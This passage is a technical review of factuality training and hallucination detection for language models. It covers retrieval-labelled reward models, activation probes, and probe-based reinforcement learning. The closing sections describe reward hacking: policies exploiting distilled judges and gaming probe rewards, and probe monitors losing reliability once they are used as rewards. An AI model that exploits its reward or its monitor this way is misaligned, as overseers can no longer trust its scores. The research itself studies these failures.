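The harm can be much larger when answers are long. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* describes a reward model built in nearly the same way. Its developers, at Baidu, sampled eight answers to each query from the base model, extracted the claims, and had a verifier label each claim using ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia. They trained the reward model on the supported and refuted claims, and it then scored new claims without retrieval. They also made a checklist for each training query of facts that the base model had stated in at least one sample and that Wikipedia supported.

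They used these rewards separately and together to train Qwen2.5-14B. Precision is the share of an answer's facts that are supported. Recall is the number of supported facts divided by a target, capped at 1. The target is 32 facts on LongWiki and 64 on LongFact, two tests of long factual answers.

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
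| None (base model) | 46.8% | 0.435 | 0.661 | 0.614 |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.424 | 0.678 | 0.729 |
| Reward model only | 69.6% | 0.724 | 0.369 | 0.633 |
| Both, best weighting | 61.2% | 0.552 | 0.681 | 0.776 |

With the reward model alone, LongWiki recall fell from the equivalent of about 21 supported facts to about 12. LongFact recall rose slightly, but by much less than with the checklist. The answers also became less appealing, winning only 36.8% of head-to-head comparisons on LongFact. Adding the checklist restored recall but lost much of the gain in precision.

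The Baidu team's method of combining scores probably made the policy more cautious than the reward model alone would have. They averaged the predicted truth of all the claims in an answer, so one claim at 0.95 beats ten claims at 0.8. Kang and colleagues' weighted sum gives the single claim 1.75 and the ten claims 10 in total. A sum rewards every claim that is likely enough to be true, which may explain why Kang and colleagues saw no overall loss of true facts, but it can also encourage padding with safe, trivial claims.

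A larger policy creates a further problem, because the conservative recipe relies on the reward model and the writer of the training answers having learned the same facts. If the policy has learned more, its answers will contain true claims that the reward model can't check, and training the reward model on them will raise its default. Collecting answers from the reward model's own base model keeps the default low, but the policy is then penalised for making those true claims. Suppose a large policy is right about 80% of the claims unfamiliar to the reward model. Each is worth +1 on average, but a reward model with a default of 0.3 scores it at −1.5, so training would teach the policy to stop making claims that it usually gets right.

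The labels can also be too strict. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) audited VeriScore, a checker similar to FActScore that uses web search. VeriScore gives true and false claims the same label if it finds no support for them. On claims where two human annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, measured precision fell by about 20 points for methods that wrote long answers. The article passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

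The search is most likely to miss supporting sources when a fact is obscure. If it fails to find the institute's annual report and the supervisor wrongly gives 1911 a grade of 0, training on that grade also lowers the score the reward model gives by default to other unfamiliar claims.

### Caution or knowledge

The comparison between the two reward models suggests that the retrieved text contributed little new knowledge. FActScore had checked both sets of training answers in the same way, and GPT-3.5's answers presumably contained more true facts that Llama 2 7B lacked. If learning such facts had been the main benefit, the standard reward model should have done better, but it did worse.

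The comparison has a weakness, however, because Kang and colleagues changed the writer of the training answers, which changed their style and typical mistakes as well as the labels on unfamiliar facts. The conservative reward model had learned from text that resembled the policy's, so it might have judged the policy better even with a different default. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, gives this concern some support. It found that reward models had more trouble with answers that models got wrong naturally than with errors that models had made on instruction. A cleaner experiment would keep Llama 2 7B's answers and change only the mix of true and false examples on unfamiliar topics.

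Caution can't be the whole explanation either. A reward model that rejected everything would train the policy to say nothing, but the policies kept their true claims while dropping false ones. The reward model must have separated many true claims from false ones, most likely by using facts already stored in Llama 2 7B, which would make this elicitation. The Baidu team describe their own method similarly, as a way to make a model express what it has already learned rather than teach it new facts.

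The results also suggest that source-backed labels are useful for this. A baseline that used the model's own estimates of which claims were true reached a FActScore of 52.0%, compared with 69.6% for training with the reward model alone. The two methods may differ in more than their labels, so the gap only roughly measures what Wikipedia added. Even if the labels account for the whole gap, they may have taught the reward model which of its own beliefs are reliable.

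With more training, a reward model could start to memorise individual examples and do better than the blind guess, but it might also become less accurate on familiar facts, as Gekhman and colleagues found in models that answer questions. The experiments in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) confirm that the new facts cause this loss of accuracy. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unfamiliar facts, but stayed stable when the researchers removed those facts from the training set. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches them to use it more efficiently.

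Kang and colleagues' account of the default has some further support, but less for reward models than for models that answer questions. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, they repeated their TriviaQA experiments on supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with Mistral 7B and found the same pattern, but they did not repeat the reward-model experiments. They also acknowledge that many real queries are only partly familiar, and that their hypothesis doesn't describe these well. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites the finding about unfamiliar queries as background to its own work, which does not count as replicating it.

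Attempts to reproduce other factuality methods are a reason for caution about the size of the gains. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five such methods, not including Kang and colleagues', and none fully reproduced its published results. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method, and none improved substantially on the untrained model in the same tests. One method had the highest precision on biographies because it averaged only 0.6 claims per answer. The rebuilt versions used small adapters and often less training than the originals, and Amatya and colleagues trained each only once, so larger runs might do better. The conservative reward model's advantage on plots is much larger than any improvement they found, but it comes from one base model that wrote more false facts than true ones before training.

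## Detectors trained on web-searched labels

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model inside their reward model, so its scores could reflect facts learned from the labels as well as facts it had already learned. Developers can instead freeze the language model, so that facts from the sources can't enter its weights, and train only a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used the same web-searched labels to train detectors with and without changes to the language model. Comparing these detectors comes close to directly testing whether the language model absorbs facts from the labels.

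The detectors flag hallucinations, meaning invented or wrong details, while a model is still writing. Checkers like FActScore are too slow for this. Obeso and colleagues score entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity occupies specific tokens and the detector can score it as soon as it appears.

### From prompts to labelled entities

LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 fact-seeking prompts, often produced vague answers, so Obeso and colleagues wrote LongFact++, which is about ten times larger. Most of it consists of 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. The rest are requests for biographies of 500 people, about 1,000 research summaries with references, and the facts of landmark American court cases. Each prompt ends with a request for as many specific details as possible, which encourages models to invent some.

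Obeso and colleagues chose famous court cases because models often refused to answer questions about lesser-known ones, and they also removed refusals from the biographies. Both choices make subjects as obscure as the Tarnbrook institute less common in the data, though an answer about a famous case can still contain obscure details.

Claude 4 Sonnet, a large language model with web search, then labelled the answers. It picked out the shortest span for each entity, searched for evidence, and labelled the entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity had to be right in its context, so a real year attached to the wrong institute counted as an error. Labelling each answer took about 45 seconds and cost $0.70, or roughly $15,400 for the 22,000 long answers in the training set.

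Obeso and colleagues counted claims labelled "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated. They told Claude to choose "Insufficient Information" for obscure claims that it couldn't confirm from the sources or its own knowledge. As with VeriScore, true claims that lack support can therefore get the same label as invented ones, so the labels reflect obscurity as well as falsity.

### The probe and its loss

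The linear probe gives each token i a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity:

p_i = σ( v · h_i + b )

Here h_i is the language model's activation vector at that token, taken 95% of the way through its layers. Training changes only v and b. For Llama-3.3-70B, h_i has 8,192 entries, so the probe has 8,193 trained parameters.

In the other version, Obeso and colleagues also trained low-rank adapters (LoRA) in the layers before the probe. The adapters can change what the activations encode, and they can also store facts.

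The loss has to deal with labels that cover more text than the error does. If the labelled span is "founded in 1924", only the year is wrong, and a detector shouldn't learn that "founded" is suspicious. The loss is

L = (1 − ω) Σ_i c_i BCE( y_i, p_i ) + ω Σ_s BCE( y_s, max p_i over tokens i in s )

BCE is the cross-entropy for yes-or-no labels, s is an annotated span, and y is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The token weight c_i is 10 inside annotated spans and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens belong to no entity. If the three words of a hallucinated span get probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the token term before weighting is 2.30 for each of the first two words, even though the detector has found the error. The span term uses only the highest probability, so it is 0.11. For a supported span, minimizing the span term lowers the highest token probability, so all the tokens have to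 score low.

During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. The token term gives a steady signal at the start, and the span term later lets the detector focus on the token that matters. At test time, an entity's score is also the highest score among its tokens.

### What the labels get wrong

A human annotator checked 50 entity spans by searching the web and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could be from about 71% to 92%.

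For a larger check, Obeso and colleagues had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages as dialogue and insert 904 factual errors. The labelling pipeline caught 729 of them, or 80.6%. Claude correctly labelled every span it extracted that contained an inserted error, so the misses were all errors it never extracted. It also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities it checked.

In training, an error missed in the labels counts as ordinary text, at a tenth of the weight of an annotated entity. It doesn't affect the entity-level test, which scores only annotated entities. A false alarm in the labels trains the detector to flag a true detail, and the test then penalises a detector that correctly leaves such a detail unflagged.

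The false alarms could severely limit the test scores. Suppose 30% of the entities in the test answers are wrong, and Claude flags all of these plus a random 15.8% of the rest. About 27% of the entities labelled as hallucinated would then be correct. A detector that classified every entity correctly would have an AUC of only 0.87 against these labels, and would catch 76% of the flagged entities at a 10% false-positive rate.

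The best detector on Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUC of 0.90. The score may be this high because more than 30% of the entities were wrong, or because Claude raised fewer false alarms on ordinary answers than on Wikipedia text, though Obeso and colleagues suspect that Wikipedia text is easier to verify. Another possibility is that the false alarms aren't random. If Claude tends to flag true but obscure details, a detector can learn to flag them too. Obeso and colleagues describe label errors as a ceiling on performance, but label errors that a detector can predict would raise its score without making it better at recognising wrong entities.

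When Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 answers, the detectors' AUC rose by about 0.01, so the results don't depend much on which of the two models did the labelling. But both are Claude models, so they may well make the same mistakes.

### How well the detectors work

Obeso and colleagues trained the detectors for the two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, on about 25,000 answers by five models, and compared them with three measures of the answering model's uncertainty. Perplexity is high when the model gave a low probability to the token it wrote, and entropy is high when it spread probability over many possible tokens. To compute semantic entropy, they sampled ten alternative continuations, grouped them by meaning, and measured how much they disagreed. The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

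| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.706 | 0.645 | 0.812 | 0.780 |
| Entropy | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.842 | 0.689 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.810 | 0.793 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.948 | 0.864 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.983 | 0.875 |

The probes' lead was largest on long answers. HealthBench consists of medical prompts that the detectors had not seen in training. The TriviaQA figures overstate every method's performance, because the test kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

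Web-searched facts are of little use for the mathematics problems in MATH, so the detectors must have learned some more general sign of error. But part of the result may come from solution length. A solution's score is its highest token score, so a long solution has more chances to score high, and models probably write longer solutions to the problems they get wrong.

At a threshold that flags 10% of the supported entities, the probe with adapters caught 72% of the hallucinated ones on LongFact with Llama-3.3-70B, and 68% with the 8B model. In an answer with 40 supported entities and 10 hallucinated ones, it would flag about seven of the hallucinated ones and four of the supported ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for deployment. False alarms at this rate would also matter to developers who use a probe as a training reward, as *Features as Rewards* does.

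In a test on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the detector monitored Llama-3.3-70B, which stopped and declined to answer whenever any token scored above 0.5. The model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Across all questions, wrong answers fell from 55% to about 9%, and right answers from 21% to about 10%.

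Asking the models directly worked much worse. When asked whether a sentence from its own long answer contained a hallucination, each model had an AUC between 0.58 and 0.68. Obeso and colleagues then fine-tuned the models with adapters to answer this question, using the same web-searched labels, but the scores barely improved. This is a bad sign for generative reward models, which also state their verdicts in words. Peng and colleagues' judge had a similar weakness when it scored whole answers directly.

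### Frozen weights against adapted weights

On LongFact, the linear probe's AUC is about 91% of the way from chance to the AUC of the probe with adapters. None of that gain can come from web facts stored in Llama-3.3-70B during probe training, because the model's weights didn't change. The probe can't store a table of founding years either, because it applies the same 8,193 parameters to every token. It has to rely on information already in the activations.

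The probe may not be using knowledge of the fact in question. It might have learned, for example, that dates and citations are often wrong. But with the 8B model, both detectors performed about equally well within each category of entity, so they aren't just flagging risky categories. They could still be using finer cues, such as a suspiciously exact statistic.

The probe may also detect whether the model is recalling something. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect recall rather than truth. It distinguishes invented details with no basis in the model's knowledge from errors caused by misleading associations learned in pretraining. The activations for these errors largely overlap with those for facts, and standard detectors fail on them. A frozen detector could therefore be good at catching an invented year for the Tarnbrook institute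 but poor at catching a widespread misconception.

The adapters raised the AUC on LongFact by another 0.038. They could in principle have done this by storing facts, because adapters can hold isolated facts when the training is designed to teach them. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026), adapters on a two-billion-parameter model learned to tell 10,000 arbitrary 13-digit numbers from all others, and stored about 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter.

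Obeso and colleagues' results are easier to explain if the adapters improved the reading of existing knowledge than if they stored new facts. LongFact++ has 20 questions on each narrow topic, and the researchers split training and test data by prompt, not by topic, so a fact stored from a training question could have helped with a test question. But with the 70B model, the adapters improved the AUC by 0.033 on both LongFact++ and HealthBench. With the 8B model, they improved it by 0.040 on both LongFact and MATH. LongFact++ also covers medicine, though, so stored facts could have helped on HealthBench too, and the 70B model gained only 0.011 on MATH.

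In a side experiment, unconstrained adapters damaged the 8B model's general abilities, lowering its MMLU accuracy from 70.9% to 63.4%. Obeso and colleagues then penalised changes in the model's next-word probabilities. With a strong penalty, MMLU accuracy was 71.2% and the model wrote almost as it had before, yet the detector kept 90% of the improvement from the adapters. The adapters seem more likely to have made existing information easier for the probe to read than to have stored new facts where they affect only the probe.

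The activations may also contain more than a linear probe can extract. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reused the LongFact annotations with a frozen Qwen2.5-7B and found that a small neural network did better than a linear probe. A nonlinear probe might therefore provide some of the adapters' improvement without changing the language model.

Experiments on ordinary fine-tuning support the same conclusion. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) taught models arbitrary labels that depended on facts the models already knew. For example, a model might learn to match Paris with "crab" and Tokyo with "zebra", under a hidden rule that each continent has its own animal. They then tested the models on cases left out of training, such as other cities. Across 70 relations, the models did better on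 these cases when a linear probe could read the underlying fact before fine-tuning. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models, and it remained strong after controlling for how well the model could recall the fact. These models learned to answer rather than to detect errors, but the result suggests that training generalizes to new subjects by building on knowledge that a linear probe can already read easily.

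Obeso and colleagues tested on new prompts, so they might also have missed some absorption, since facts that the adapters stored about the training questions would mostly have gone unnoticed. A more direct test would give both detectors new answers to the training prompts and check whether the adapters help more there than on new prompts. The study also lacks a control trained on labels that Claude gave without searching, so no one can tell how much the searches contributed, even to the linear probe.

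### Reading another model's answers

A reward model usually scores text that a different model wrote. When Obeso and colleagues applied each of their five detectors with adapters to the other models' answers, the AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on answers from the detector's own model. A detector scoring another model's text has no access to that model's uncertainty, so it has to rely on the text and its own knowledge.

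Detectors built on larger models did better on every model's answers, and every detector did worse on answers from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models state true facts that a smaller detector doesn't know and so can't confirm. They also note that larger models had larger adapters under the same settings, which may explain part of the larger detectors' advantage.

Using frozen models of different sizes avoids the problem of adapter size. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) split long answers into single claims, labelled each claim with the help of retrieved documents, and trained probes to predict the labels from a frozen model's activations. All the probes in the table below classified claims written by GPT-4o mini.

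| Frozen model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.708 |

Larger models are therefore better detectors even without adapters. Their longer activation vectors give the probe more features to use, but a natural explanation is that larger models know more. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) likewise found that models caught more of their own false statements on topics where they could answer more questions correctly.

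The claim that larger models' answers are harder to judge has weaker support. Han and colleagues' 3B probe got slightly worse as the model writing the claims got larger, falling from 0.726 on its own model's claims to 0.700 on the 405B model's. But the 8B probe improved from 0.741 to 0.767, and the 70B probe from 0.745 to 0.773. Some of these tests may have covered only about 30 people, so differences of this size could depend on who was in the sample.

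A better writer might also be harder to judge for other reasons. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) found GPT-4 the hardest of six models for a detector that had not trained on its answers, and attributes this to GPT-4 making fewer and different errors. Label noise could have the same effect. In the earlier calculation, a perfect detector had an AUC of 0.87 when 30% of the entities were wrong. If only 10% are wrong and the labeller still flags 15.8% of the true ones, most flagged entities are true and the perfect detector's AUC drops to 0.71. A lower score on a better model's answers therefore doesn't show that the detector lacks the relevant facts.

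### Subjects outside the training set

Obeso and colleagues' detectors did well on HealthBench, but *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested the released detectors, including the adapters, on other sets of long answers and found performance close to chance. The labels may explain the difference. Claude labelled the HealthBench answers with the same procedure as the training answers, so a detector that had learned what Claude tends to flag would do well there and might fail against labels from another source. The other datasets may also count errors that aren't tied to a single entity, which these detectors don't target.

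Other detectors have also performed poorly on new subjects. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on the activity of individual neurons. Their AUC was 0.783 within a subject area and 0.563 across areas. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), detectors trained on questions about scientists judged answers about other kinds of entity without further training. SAPLMA, a small classifier on hidden states, scored 0.606, and another detector scored 0.471, slightly worse than guessing. A method that perturbs the model and tracks its response scored 0.931 on the same questions, so the model evidently held useful information about the new subjects that the other detectors missed.

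Detectors tend to transfer better between question-answering benchmarks. In *TriLens* (2026), SAPLMA's average AUC fell from 0.778 to 0.678 on benchmarks it had not been trained on, while the AUC of the paper's own detector fell only from 0.907 to 0.848. The detector in *DRIFT* (2026) mostly scored between 0.75 and 0.93 on unfamiliar benchmarks when given both the question and the answer. Moving between these benchmarks is an easier test than moving to a new subject, because they share a format and much general knowledge.

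How well a detector transfers between datasets also depends on the underlying language model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained the same kind of probe on three models and tested each probe on datasets it wasn't trained on. The probe on Llama kept 81% of its lead over always guessing the more common label, but the probes on Gemma and Qwen did worse on average than that guess.

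Wider training data seems to help. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long ones, even with more short examples, while probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 on short ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that, on Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on several kinds of true and false statement failed to detect lies told to please the user, but a probe trained on all the kinds together worked on every one. The frozen model therefore contains a direction that separates true from false across all of these datasets, but training on a narrow set of labels may not find it.

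## Reinforcement learning with a reward learned from web-searched labels

A detector like those of Obeso and colleagues can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, but its mistakes matter more there because the model being trained can learn to exploit them. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of language models, tried this in *Features as Rewards*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large model with web search, check claims written by the much smaller Gemma-3-12B-IT. They trained probes on a frozen copy of Gemma to predict Gemini's verdicts, then trained Gemma on the probes' scores without any web searches during reinforcement learning.

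The main result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations, is for the trained model combined with probes that interrupt it when it seems to be wrong. On its own, the trained model makes about 10% fewer errors than the original.

### Grading claims and repairs

Gemma wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 LongFact++ prompts, averaging 65 checkable claims per answer. Gemini extracted the claims and searched the web to label them with the same three classes as Obeso and colleagues. It checked each claim twice and labelled the claim as lacking enough information if the verdicts differed. Of about 5 million claims, 65.5% were supported, 22.9% were not, and 11.6% lacked enough information. Unlike Obeso and colleagues, Prasad and colleagues don't count this last class as errors, which is fairer to claims that are true but obscure.

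Gemini also graded Gemma's attempts to repair its unsupported claims. Prasad and colleagues showed Gemma these claims, told it that a grader had flagged them, and asked it to maintain, correct or retract each one. Gemma maintained 39%, corrected 48% and retracted 13%. Gemini accepted 69% of the retractions, which just had to withdraw the doubtful part, but only 15% of the corrections, which had to supply the right fact. In most of the failed corrections, Gemma had changed something without fixing the error, as it would if it changed the Tarnbrook institute's founding year from 1924 to 1908.

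Because Gemma wrote all the claims, the labels should make the probes cautious about unfamiliar facts, as in Kang and colleagues' conservative reward model.

### From a doubtful claim to an update

Suppose the policy writes that the Tarnbrook institute was "founded in 1924". The frozen Gemma processes the answer, and four probes read its activations at different stages. A localization probe marks the words that make up the claim. A classification probe combines the activations across those words and estimates the probability that the claim is unsupported. If that probability is at least 0.7, the claim may be sent for repair.

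The policy then receives the claim in a separate prompt and writes 32 repairs. Some may give a new year, and others may state that the policy doesn't know. The frozen Gemma processes each repair. A third probe estimates the probability q_c that Gemini would accept a correction, and a fourth estimates the corresponding probability q_r for a retraction. Training increases the probability of repairs whose reward exceeds their group's average and decreases the probability of the rest.

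The probes supply only the factual part of the reward. The frozen Gemma, prompted as a judge, also checks whether each repair is readable and specific, and whether it does what the policy said it would do. An unreadable or badly formatted repair earns −0.2. A vague repair earns 0, as does one that mentions the grading exercise. The remaining repairs earn

correction: q_c

retraction: 0.65 (q_r − λ)

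with q_c and q_r − λ limited to the range from 0.1 to 0.95. A correction that is less specific than it should be can earn at most 0.65. There is also a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the policy.

λ starts at 0 and rises whenever retractions exceed 40% of the valid repairs. This is needed because retracting is much easier than correcting. If the probes give a new founding year a 40% chance of being right and a retraction an 80% chance of being accepted, the retraction initially earns a reward of 0.52 and the correction 0.40. Once λ reaches 0.4, the retraction earns only 0.26, so guessing the year gives the policy a higher reward. The target ratio of corrections to retractions therefore affects how often the policy guesses.

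Keeping a claim never earns a positive reward, even if the claim is true and the probe flagged it by mistake. Before training, Gemma kept about 37% of the true claims that the probe wrongly flagged, but after training it kept almost none, in effect treating every flagged claim as wrong.

The appendix shows that the probes and the policy trained on the same set of prompts. Reinforcement learning used 32 prompts per update for 360 updates, or at most 11,520 of the 20,040 training prompts. Gemini had checked earlier answers to nearly all of them. This is the easiest of the four transfer cases because only the answers are new.

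Any facts the probes absorbed in training could have helped them with these prompts. Gemma's weights were frozen, so such facts would have to be stored in the probes, which are much larger than Obeso and colleagues' linear probe. The correction probe's two main weight matrices alone have about 8 million parameters. Prasad and colleagues didn't test whether the probes judged repairs more accurately on training prompts than on new ones. But they evaluated the policy on 999 held-out prompts about people, medicine, law and citations, so the reported gains don't come from repeating the training questions.

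### Where the 58% comes from

The table shows the number of errors per answer, averaged over three sets of sampled answers. The untrained model also has three sets, so the trained results probably come from a single training run.

| Stage | Errors per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy, writing alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained policy, with repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
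| The same, after counting the effect of the repairs themselves | 7.4 | 58% |

The first 10 points come from a change in the policy. The next 35 come from inserting repairs into the answer, because the policy makes fewer mistakes in the text that follows. The last 13 come from repairs that resolve errors, minus the harm done to true claims. The number of errors left is

G + W − C(F + R)

where G is the number of errors the policy writes, W the number of true claims it wrongly changes or withdraws, C the number of errors the probes catch, and F and R the shares of caught errors that it corrects and retracts. With the reported values, this is 9.6 + 0.9 − 5.4 × 0.58, or about 7.4. The repairs resolve about three errors per answer, and nearly two of those are retractions, which leave the wrong claim in the text and then withdraw it.

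These results use best-of-32 sampling. For each flagged claim, the policy generates 32 repairs, a majority vote decides whether to correct or retract the claim, and the repair with the highest score from the relevant probe goes into the answer.

The 58% reduction in errors comes partly from the monitoring system and partly from training. By the paper's counts, the monitoring system alone cuts untrained Gemma's errors by about 31% when probes flag its claims and it inserts one repair for each. The trained policy makes about 57% fewer errors under the same conditions, and choosing among 32 repairs adds little more than one point. Reinforcement learning therefore adds about 26 points with the probes running and 10 without them.

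Inserted repairs have such a large effect partly because a model that corrects an early mistake doesn't build on it. Goodfire's web page on *Features as Rewards* suggests that repairs may also make the model more careful in general. Answers with repairs contain slightly fewer claims (59 instead of 64), but this explains little of the improvement, because the share of claims that are wrong also falls, from about 28% to 16%.

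The repairs make the answers worse to read, interrupting the text about six times per answer, mostly with phrases like "actually, let me check that". In about 3% of answers, a bad repair disrupts the rest of the text. When asked about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy first corrected a detail, then wrote that it had never heard of the case, and spent the rest of the answer discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

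### Retracting before correcting

In intermediate results, the policy learned to retract much sooner than it learned to correct. The table covers answers with no inserted repairs and answers with only one repair per flagged claim.

| Training steps | Caught errors corrected | Caught errors retracted | Errors in the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 17.5 |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 17.5 |
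| 120 | 9% | 27% | 17.1 |
| 300 | 13% | 43% | 15.4 |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 15.8 |

After 60 steps, the policy resolved as many caught errors as it did at the end of training, but almost entirely by backing down. The rising λ then pushed it towards corrections, which it learned slowly. Only then did its original answers improve.

That improvement is a side effect, because the reward covered only the repairs. Practice at recalling the right fact for a correction may help the policy recall it the first time, which would be elicitation. The policy may also have become more careful about what it claims.

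A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning supports the view that training on the probes' scores draws out what the model already knows rather than teaching it new facts. Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the data used to train the two repair probes. The number of training steps suggests that they used only the roughly 177,000 repairs that Gemini had accepted, including about 76,000 corrections that had passed a web search. With the probes running, the fine-tuned model made 39% fewer errors, compared with 31% fewer for Gemma without fine-tuning. But its original answers to new prompts showed no measurable improvement, whereas training on the probes' scores did improve them. The comparison used only one fine-tuned model and one set of answers, and the model may have absorbed facts that the test prompts didn't cover.

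### Gemma's activations and Gemma's opinion

The classification probe had an AUC of 0.94 on held-out answers by the original Gemma. That test was easier than real use because Gemini had already marked where each claim began and ended. When the system runs on the trained policy's own activations, with the localization probe marking claims and repairs going into the text, 85% of the claims it flags are wrong, and it flags 56% of all wrong claims. The 0.7 threshold favours precision over recall, and Prasad and colleagues didn't tune it for the test.

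The precision may be too high because of how the probe's flags were matched to Gemini's verdicts. If the probe flagged a claim where Gemini had found no error, Gemini checked the claim again, and the flag was counted as correct if the new verdict was "not supported". Claims that Gemini had already marked as wrong didn't get a similar second check.

Prasad and colleagues tested whether Gemma could have judged the repairs itself by asking it to write a score from 1 to 10 for each. For each error, they sampled 256 repairs from the untrained model and selected one using either Gemma's scores or the probes'. The repairs selected with the probes resolved 34% of the caught errors, compared with 22% for Gemma's scores and 17% for a single repair with no selection. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's written scores hallucinated more than before, but they found the experiment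 too expensive to repeat with the final method.

The comparison is unequal because the probes learned from more than 600,000 graded repairs, while Gemma had only a prompt. A fairer test would fine-tune Gemma to state the same grades in words, although such fine-tuning barely helped when Obeso and colleagues tried it with claims.

### What the probes save

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini as the reward for the first 300 steps would have cost $344,064. Each step involves 32,768 repairs, and they assume one search per repair at $35 per thousand searches. Computing the rewards with probes took 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors. At $2.40 an hour for each processor, that comes to about $3,818, or one-ninetieth of the estimate for Gemini. Goodfire's web page gives a cost of about $2,500 for the training run, but the difference is trivial compared with the cost of searching.

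The estimate for Gemini is probably too low because it leaves out the price of the model's own tokens. The figure for the probes leaves out the cost of the labels used to train them. Checking 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, takes about a million requests, and grading the repairs took another 660,000. At the same price per search, these labels would cost about $58,000. With the labels included, the probes are about six times cheaper than Gemini for a single run. The savings grow if the developers train several policies with the same probes, and some of the labels are also used for the monitor.

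A search-based reward might also need fewer steps to reach the same accuracy, because its scores would be more reliable. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include this in their calculation.

### One grader for labels and results

Like FActScore in Kang and colleagues' experiments, Gemini supplied both the training labels and the evaluation, with the same prompts and search tools. If its searches often miss the evidence for obscure but true claims, the probe can learn to flag them. When the policy retracts one, Gemini counts it as a resolved error, although the answer has lost a true statement. The 58% therefore measures a reduction in what Gemini labels as errors, and the results would not reveal a mistake that Gemini makes consistently.

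Prasad and colleagues manually audited more than 500 random examples over the course of the project, repeating the web searches and checking whether each label made sense in context. This probably caught the worst faults in the prompts, but they don't report how often Gemini was wrong, which an audit of that size could have estimated to within three or four percentage points. Goodfire has also published a selection of answers from before and after training, with the flagged claims and repairs highlighted, so outsiders can check some of the verdicts.

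Without inserted repairs, the policy made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't reduce its errors simply by leaving claims out. But it may have replaced risky details with safe ones, or with details too obscure for Gemini to check, which don't count as errors. The number of supported claims per answer would help to settle this, but the results give only the total numbers of claims and errors.

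Gemini also compared the two models' answers for accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity, and preferred the trained policy's answer in 508 of 999 cases (51%). This suggests no large loss of quality, though the margin of error is about three percentage points and Gemini is again the judge.

The benchmark checks don't depend on Gemini. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and scores on the nine other benchmarks changed by a point or less. However, the test set-up seems to have worked badly for mathematics, since the original Gemma scored 23.3% on MATH, while its developers report 83.8%. Prasad and colleagues suggest that prompting and answer extraction may explain such gaps. If the MATH test missed most of the model's ability, it could also have missed damage to that ability.

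### Learning to please the reward

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes a general concern that using a probe as a reward may make it unreliable as a monitor.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested how far a policy can exploit a distilled judge. They had a large model, gpt-oss-120b, grade answers to general queries on a scale from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the grades. They then trained policies using rewards from the small judges, and periodically graded the policies' answers with the large model. None of the judges had sources, so any failure comes from distillation and optimization alone.

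Policies trained with the small judges that output only a score eventually received nearly full marks from those judges, while the large model's marks for the same policies fell sharply. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the original policy didn't prevent it either.

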